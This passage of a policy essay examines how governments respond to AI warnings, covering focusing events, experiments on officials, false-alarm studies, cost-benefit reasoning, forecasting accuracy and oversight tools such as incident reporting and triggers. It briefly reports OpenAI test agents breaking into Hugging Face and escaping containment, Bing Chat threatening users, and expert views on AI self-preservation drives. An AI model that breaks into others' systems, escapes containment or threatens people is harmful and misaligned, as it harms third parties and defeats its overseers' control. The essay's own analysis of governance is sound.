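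In 2026 there were break-ins, finished bills and a worried public shortly before an election. Kingdon's defenders can answer that political conditions were wrong, because the president and the Speaker of the House opposed new rules. They are probably right, but if people can recognise an opening only after a law has passed, Kingdon's theory can explain any result and predict very little.

### Incidents

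The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect politics. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful incidents that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such an event moves an existing problem up the agenda and strengthens groups that already wanted change. It tends to lead to more change where specialists are organised and have proposals ready.

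Governments acted without an incident in three of the eight cases, so an incident is not necessary. The size of an incident is also a poor guide to the response. The federal government cleared leaded petrol for sale after twelve men had died making the lead additive, but it planned to vaccinate 213 million people after one recruit died of swine flu at Fort Dix. The recruit's death frightened officials because it reminded them of the 1918 flu pandemic.

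An incident may affect what a government does more than whether it acts. The deaths at the lead plants led to better ventilation and medical checks in factories, but people in the street went on breathing exhaust. Earlier American measures had largely neglected controls during AI training. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers them, and the break-ins are the obvious reason. The ozone hole is an exception, because it sped up the negotiations but had little effect on the size of the cuts.

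### Cheap remedies and the power to act

Governments usually took the less burdensome measure first. They banned CFCs in spray cans years before they restricted them in refrigerators. California's governor vetoed a bill that could have blocked the release of AI models, then signed one that mainly required developers to publish plans and report incidents. Comparing the two bills is unusually informative because the state, governor and main sponsor were the same, but the comparison is imperfect because the evidence about biological weapons had grown stronger between the two decisions.

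This explanation fails most clearly for leaded petrol. Alcohol could have stopped engine knock for perhaps not much more money, but the companies selling lead would have lost their product. A remedy therefore has to do little harm to anyone who can block it. The swine flu programme cost the government little by federal standards, yet it stalled for weeks because insurers feared the legal bills. In 2026 a duty to report break-ins would have cost AI companies very little, but President Trump had built his policy on opposing regulation, so agreeing to one would have hurt him politically.

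It also mattered whether the officials the experts persuaded had the legal power to act. The NIH could attach rules to its grants, and Biden could sign an executive order. In 1925 the Surgeon General could do little more than hold a conference. Ford needed money from Congress, but he got it in about three weeks because he asked for an appropriation rather than a new system of regulation. Across the eight cases, the speed of action depended less on the quality of the warning than on whether the remedy was cheap and someone already had the power to impose it.

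### What experiments on officials have found

Several researchers have tested how expert advice affects officials' decisions by giving information to some officials and withholding it from others. Comparing the two groups can show what officials would have done without the advice, which case histories can't.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 American state and local policymakers about needle exchanges for drug users, bans on genetically modified food and rent control. Some first read a sentence reporting that researchers at several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not make affordable housing more available overall. These participants moved towards the experts' position by about 8% of the scale on modified food and 9% on rent control. The 4% shift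 on needle exchanges was too small to distinguish from chance.

Republicans and Democrats changed their views by similar amounts, even when the finding favored the other party's position. But Lee notes in an appendix that many participants already agreed with the experts and so could shift only a little, which means the survey can't rule out party bias. When he counted only whether people ended up agreeing with the experts, Republicans responded more than Democrats to the finding on rent control.

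An experiment tested how 232 elected local officials responded to strong and weak evidence. Each official read about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws and a policing method called focused deterrence. Strong evidence, from several large studies, increased officials' support by about one point on a seven-point scale, according to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. A single small study or an anecdote hardly changed their support. Conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing.

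Both surveys measured opinions minutes after people had read something. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tracked what governments did. Of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016, the researchers invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session about trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payments. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised a town's likelihood of using them by 10 percentage points.

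This is the best evidence that research can change policy, because the mayors had to act. But the letters were cheap and simple, as were many of the measures that governments adopted in the eight cases. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 officials, they found that people gave more weight to larger studies, although about a quarter did not change their beliefs.

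Danish researchers got a more discouraging result from 954 city councillors. They gave the councillors invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, or how many citizens with each of two road contractors, and asked which had done better. One provider satisfied 84% and the other 75%, so there was only one right answer, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. About three-quarters got it right when the providers were called A and B.

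The researchers then relabelled the providers as public and private, a distinction that is contested in Danish politics. Now 84% to 98% of the councillors whose views best fitted the correct answer got it right, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views it most contradicted. More evidence did not close the gap between the two groups in another test. When the private provider was better, the gap grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the number of comparisons rose from one to five, mainly because the councillors who liked the answer got it right more often.

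One likely reason for the difference is that the Danish councillors had to interpret figures themselves, while the American officials and Brazilian mayors were given a conclusion. Prejudice may affect how officials read figures more than how they respond to a clear conclusion from experts.

All of these experiments tested information that was already settled. The trials of tax letters were finished, and the Danish tables had a correct answer. A warning about a new technology is a forecast, and nobody can give an official several large studies of a disaster that hasn't happened. The survey of 232 officials suggests that such a warning might look like weak evidence and change few minds, yet President Ford and most of Congress acted on a guess about swine flu. The experiments are therefore of little use for predicting how officials respond to fear of blame, which affected both Ford's decision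 and the year-2000 repairs. They also involved local politicians, most of whom were deciding matters with far lower stakes.

### Which experts, and what happens when they disagree

An official who wants expert advice on AI first has to choose which experts to ask. Someone who builds language models may know little about how people could lose control of such a model, just as the molecular biologists of 1975 knew little about epidemics.

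In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. He found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always control, and agreed more often that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

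People who knew the safety literature less well were also less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. That may be partly true, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. About 90% of the people he emailed did not reply, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a fellowship he took part in. Giving participants a short text about the dangers barely changed their views.

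The two camps seem to disagree about what counts as good evidence. Engineers tend to reason from systems they can test, while safety theorists reason from what much more capable systems might do. They are not one epistemic community by Haas's definition, because they don't share standards for judging a claim. This disagreement makes it easier for a politician to find a respected expert on either side, as with California's vetoed bill, which Yoshua Bengio supported and Fei-Fei Li opposed.

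A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), tried to reduce accidental disagreement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. They estimated that sensible, affordable precautions would lower it to about 12%.

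These alarming figures rest on a broad definition of "catastrophe": more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or very large damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. An official who heard only "one in five" could easily picture the wrong event, as the American health secretary did in 1976 when he turned a possible epidemic into a prediction of a million deaths.

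The experts also worried about different things. Each could name three top concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. They agreed much more about who should act. For most risks, they held developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies mainly responsible, and considered users and the public the most exposed.

Disagreement of this kind is a serious obstacle to a ban, which is hard to defend unless the danger is both large and likely. It is a much smaller obstacle to testing or incident reporting. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought other people exaggerated those risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time. Ozone experts disagreed for a decade about how large the ozone loss was, but they agreed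 enough about the chemistry to justify banning spray cans that could be replaced. Unanimous agreement can also mislead, as it did when Ford asked for a show of hands.

### Do company leaders warn out of self-interest?

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who sell it, which was mostly not true of the historical cases. Critics suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can afford lawyers, audits and licences that would ruin a small rival, so strict rules could protect its position. Warnings also advertise how powerful its product is.

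In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was answering Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as the columnist Dave Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

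In September 2026, after several company heads had called for slower AI development, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about, and accused Dario Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) also quotes Vice President Vance, who said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse.

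Some evidence supports this suspicion. Sam Altman proposed licences for advanced models in 2023, when OpenAI was the market leader. A joint slowdown would spare the leading companies from competing with one another. Companies also gained access to governments by talking about danger. The heads of three laboratories met the British prime minister before most critics of the industry got a hearing.

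But companies have often fought rules they would have supported if they were seeking regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first bill, although it covered only models too expensive for a start-up to train. The law that followed puts its main duties on large developers, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups hardly applies to it. His complaint is stronger against the many other state AI laws, but he would need to show that Anthropic was behind them.

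Anthropic's warnings have not won the company much favour in Washington either. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced ones. Companies may also want regulation for reasons other than crushing rivals, since predictable rules are useful to a business even if they are strict. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

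Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo reported that he also said working with start-ups had made the company favour a single federal standard. Clark has an interest in the dispute, but so does his accuser, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups.

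People with less to gain, including critics of Anthropic, give the same warning about AI as the company does, and a plan to win it favourable rules can't explain why. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026 and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Bengio and Stuart Russell, both academics, have asked for stricter rules than most companies want. None of this proves them right. People who leave in alarm are not typical of their colleagues, because less worried employees tend to stay, and dramatic resignations attract attention.

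A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs when it finally supported a ban, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. The makers of leaded petrol had an equally strong motive to say their product was safe. Officials can deal with both self-interested warnings and self-interested reassurances by checking the claims, and by 2026 they could check some of those made about AI. Nine months after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside investigators confirmed what had happened.

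Suspicion is more useful when a company proposes the remedy, because a firm that is honest about a danger may still prefer the rule that costs its rivals most. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. California came fairly close to this approach when its governor vetoed the first bill and then asked academics what should replace it.

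## How strong the response should be when the form of the harm is unknown

An official who takes a warning seriously still has to decide how strongly to respond. If most warnings were false alarms, she would have good reason to do very little, so it matters how common false alarms are.

### Counting false alarms

In the largest attempt to count false positives in regulation, Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged cases. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already reached the same result.

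The researchers collected cases that somebody had described as overregulation or a health scare, and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken a regulatory measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later research gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. To judge this, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise on national agencies or scientific journals. Their list breaks down as follows:

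| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without government action | 11 | The claim that a measles vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where they overlooked radioactive waste |
| Remedy with risks of its own | 6 | Removing nitrites from bacon, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
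| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, a maize disease and food irradiation. In 1977 American officials required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, but most scientists now think it does not cause it in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided the country should plant extra maize because it expected a blight to ruin the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did much less damage. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs, between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

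Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that their criteria could classify non-existent risks as real. He said they had called one risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, and others because nobody had found a safe level of exposure. He also said they had treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, and uncertain statistical links as proof of cause.

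Cox's examples mostly concern the 28 "real" risks, but the 32 unsettled cases matter at least as much. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was high confidence that it involved no harm, so every doubtful case, such as genetically modified organisms, counted against the critics of regulation. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and to have involved government action, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the standard of proof.

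Even a perfect classification would not show how often warnings are false, because the list is a collection of complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings. One would expect such a list to be full of false alarms, so the best evidence for Hansen and Tickner's view is that people looking for overreaction so often picked a real hazard. The list omits the year-2000 repairs, which fall outside health and the environment, and the rules on recombinant DNA. It also leaves out rules that cost far too much for the small but real risk they address, since the researchers asked whether the risk existed, not whether the rule was worth having.

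Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms tend to be short-lived, because officials can quickly spot overregulation. The swine flu programme ended within a year, though the government then faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid out $83 million. But restrictions on food irradiation and Europe's rules on genetically modified crops both lasted well over a decade.

The review is good evidence against the claim that governments usually regulate imaginary dangers. But it can't be used to estimate how likely the next warning about AI is to be false, so officials have to weigh that warning on its own evidence.

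### What a response is worth

The National Academies describe an early way of doing this, by an analyst named Page, who assumed that a substance either causes cancer or does not, and wanted regulators to balance the cost of false alarms against that of missed warnings. The Academies note that real problems are rarely so black and white. A more flexible rule is to take a measure if

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss averted > cost of the measure

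The share of the harm that a safeguard would avert is just as important as the probability of the harm, though people argue mostly about the probability. That share depends on the form the harm takes. A safeguard that would work well against the disaster experts have described may do very little against the one that happens.

Suppose AI might cause either of two disasters, each costing $1 trillion. Experts have described scenario A in detail but have said little about scenario B, which is in fact three times as likely. One possible measure is designed for A. The other is general, such as outside audits and incident reports, and works moderately well against both.

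| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Averted by the measure built for A | 40%, or $2 billion | 5%, or $0.75 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Averted by the general measure | 15%, or $0.75 billion | 15%, or $2.25 billion | $3 billion |

The general measure is worth slightly more, even though it is much weaker against the disaster everyone is discussing. If it costs $2 billion, the net gain is $1 billion.

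The result depends on how much of the total risk comes from scenario A. That share is a quarter here, but if it were above two-sevenths, or about 29%, the measure built for A would be the better one. An official who trusts the experts' description slightly more should therefore choose the measure built for A. She could also pay for both. If each costs $2 billion and they work independently, together they would avert about $5.3 billion for $4 billion, a larger net gain than either gives alone.

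The rule counts only the average loss. A government that wants insurance against the worst case could reasonably spend somewhat more than the rule allows.

### Acting now or waiting a year

The official could also study the risk first. Suppose a year's research will show whether the total risk is 10% or zero, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is 10%. The expected risk is then a fifth of 10%, or 2%, which matches the earlier figure.

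If the research shows that the risk is real, the general measure will avert 15% of a $100 billion expected loss, or $15 billion. If there is no risk, she spends nothing. As long as the disaster can't happen during the year, the two choices compare like this:

- **Act now:** $3 billion − $2 billion = $1 billion
- **Wait, then act if the risk is real:** 1/5 × ($15 billion − $2 billion) = $2.6 billion

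Waiting looks much better because the official will probably save the $2 billion. But the disaster might happen while she waits. If a share *f* of the risk falls within that year, the measure can avert only what is left:

1/5 × ($15 billion × (1 − *f*) − $2 billion) = $2.6 billion − $3 billion × *f*

This is more than $1 billion if *f* is below 1.6/3, or about 53%. Waiting is therefore better unless more than about half the danger comes in the first year.

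If she learns nothing from the research, she still thinks the risk is 2% after a year, and the measure is then worth only $1 billion − $3 billion × *f*. That is less than it would have been worth at the start, unless there was no danger in the first year. Real research usually falls between these extremes. If a fifth of the risk falls in the first year, waiting is better only if the study has more than about a 38% chance of settling the question.

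Research can settle some kinds of uncertainty but not others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an asteroid that in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would hit. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation probably won't turn that into a yes or a no. They think the danger of AI systems pursuing catastrophic goals of their own is more like the asteroid. If they are right, research on that danger is valuable, provided that the companies share what they know.

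So far the $2 billion has been a single payment that the government can't get back. If the measure instead costs $200 million a year for ten years and the government can cancel it at any time, acting and waiting differ only in the first year, because the research goes ahead either way. Acting in that year costs $200 million and averts $3 billion × *f*, where *f* is the share of the risk that falls in that year, so it is worthwhile if *f* is more than about 7%. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the government should wait before making the single payment but should start the cancellable measure now.

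### How good are AI forecasts?

How much of the risk falls in the next year depends partly on how fast AI improves, which experts have often underestimated. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters by more.

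A newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems in this version, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

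In spring 2026 the panel's median expert forecast for METR's measure of task length at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Other forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on four well-known tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

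Underestimating hacking is the most worrying of these errors, given what happened in 2026. Officials should probably assume that new abilities will arrive somewhat earlier than the median expert expects, which leaves less time to wait for research. But these surveys mostly covered forecasts of what AI could do, which is only part of forecasting harm, as the warnings about election deepfakes showed. Experts may underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate the damage it will do.

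### The case against demanding proof first

The worked example assumes that the research happens by itself. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that insists on strong evidence before it regulates may never get that evidence.

Published evidence can understate a technology's risks, partly because companies choose what to publish. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Companies may even avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

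Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with an AI system, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence.

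They list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. They think letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals would encourage companies to match the industry's best practice, but none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed this.

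This is a strong argument for registers and incident reports. If a register includes some harmless models by mistake, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, a risk that Casper and colleagues reasonably call "practically negligible". An outside assessment is a heavier burden. If a company must wait for one before releasing a model, and qualified assessors are scarce, a process rule can delay a product much as a temporary ban would.

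Casper and colleagues also show that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't make every such call dishonest. Russell Alexander was right to want more evidence before anyone received the swine flu vaccine. He also wanted to prepare in the meantime, whereas the tobacco companies wanted governments to do nothing.

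### The case for resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They also want transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they count among "no regret" policies because they would help whatever turns out to be true about AI. They disagree with people who want to restrict who may build or release powerful models.

They would rather improve resilience, meaning a society's ability to deal with harm. For cyberattacks, this means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their systems. For biological weapons, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and keeping track of dangerous materials. These defences work even if the attacker never used AI, which makes them attractive when nobody knows what form the harm will take.

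*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight Institute, argues that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. It adds that a government that wanted more time would need to license models and control what researchers publish, and would face the same demand with every new technology.

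They recall that the American government once limited exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Court rulings and later executive branch decisions undid the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also point to programs that have long found security flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs were freely available to attackers, but defenders used them too and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better.

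Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation used in the worked example. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. For an AI catastrophe there are no past cases and no precise model, so any probability is a personal judgement. These judgements often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is a good reason to distrust a single answer. But an official who refuses to estimate still has to act or wait, and either choice implies some view of the odds. She can at least try several probabilities to see which disagreements would change her decision.

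They also argue that a free society should not limit liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument deserves weight, especially when the proposal is a ban. But inaction can also depend on a controversial belief. A government that leaves a technology alone because it thinks the danger is small exposes everyone to that danger, including people who reasonably disagree.

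Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is weakest on what can go wrong before a model is in use. They expected organisations to give AI important tasks only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, so that faults would show up early. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no important task, because OpenAI was still testing them. Either stronger defences at Hugging Face or better containment at OpenAI might have stopped them. A handful of AI companies can contain their agents more easily than every school and hospital can prepare for an attack.

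Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because these spread the means of defence, but they accept that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They are also fairly sympathetic to testing before release, because even a few months' delay could give defenders time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

They argue that resilience is neglected because it needs so much cooperation. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to work together, and thousands of organisations have to change their habits, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

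*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should prepare for a broad range of scenarios and build the capacity to respond, because experts disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive, what form it will take and what dangers it will bring. Like stockpiling vaccine, this avoids committing the government to one forecast, but it helps only if officials can use the new capacity quickly and have the legal power to do so.

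### What nuclear history can teach

Many proposals for controlling AI copy the controls on nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history.

Researchers disagree about how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds. Inspectors can look for uranium, but AI is software that anyone can copy. Private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international bodies can respond. Governments also disagree about its dangers, whereas the diplomats who negotiated nuclear treaties knew from Hiroshima what they were trying to prevent. This last difference matters most when the form of the harm is unknown.

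Several of the works suggest controlling advanced computer chips the way governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects and few companies make them, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Controlling them also does nothing about a finished model that someone has stolen.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international organisation should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. China could respond the same way to an AI treaty that froze the current ranking. Another work notes that Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the atomic bomb despite very tight security.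 It concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will give them time.

These warnings are sensible, but Hatz's standard for a useful comparison is very low. She counts a comparison as a success even when a researcher finds that a nuclear policy would *not* work for AI, so almost any comparison succeeds. She also selected works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is no surprise that they contain some.

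The rules for nuclear power stations may be more helpful than weapons treaties. The modern approach to reactor safety requires operators to show that certain risks stay below a set level. Some of the works Hatz reviews recommend the same for AI, and oversight during development and testing as well as use. Checks at those stages could have applied to the agents that escaped in 2026.

### Tools for changing course

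A government that might be wrong in either direction needs ways to notice its mistake and correct it.

**Incident reporting** is the cheapest of these. One work in Hatz's review advises AI developers to decide in advance which events they will report. A fixed list like California's will omit unexpected incidents, so it should end with a general category, such as any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers. Victims also need somewhere to report, since they may notice a break-in before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Because the companies that test most carefully will find the most problems, penalties should fall on companies that hide incidents rather than those that report them.

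Audits can reduce the risk directly and supply evidence about it. Governments could make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them by dividing the work, as in a proposal that Hatz describes. Private firms would check a company's management and security under public supervision, while government staff would test the most dangerous abilities themselves. Britain and the United States already employ such testers, so this would be fairly easy to start.

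**Triggers** let people agree on a response before the pressure is at its worst. They work only if someone can measure the condition that sets them off. A trigger written for one kind of disaster will also miss another, as the Frontier Act's trigger might have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

A trigger is also weak if the organisation it restrains can change it. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the abilities of its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By then Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help novices make biological weapons, which made a pause under the original policy more likely.

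A reasonable defence of the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the public may get equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But that was also true in 2023, when the company made the promise. Competition is a much better argument for putting the trigger into law, where it would bind the rivals too. Legislators can also weaken an inconvenient law, but only in public and by a vote.

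**Expiry dates** end a rule unless legislators renew it. They could have made European legislators reconsider the rules on genetically modified crops much sooner. But politics may influence renewal more than evidence does. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it, while Congress made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent. Expiry dates make most sense for bans and licensing requirements, which impose a large burden for as long as they last. There is little reason to set one for incident reporting, because legislators will need the reports to decide whether to renew a ban.

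**Scheduled reviews** leave a rule in place but require someone to examine it by a set date, as the Montreal Protocol did. Hansen and Tickner recommend building such a review into every precautionary decision. A fixed date matters less when many people are pressing for a change, as biologists did with the recombinant DNA rules. When nobody is, both the date and what happens if officials miss it matter more. For example, the EU could have made its compute threshold double every year unless the Commission decided otherwise. The Commission would then have had to explain why it was keeping the old figure, whereas now it can keep it without deciding anything.
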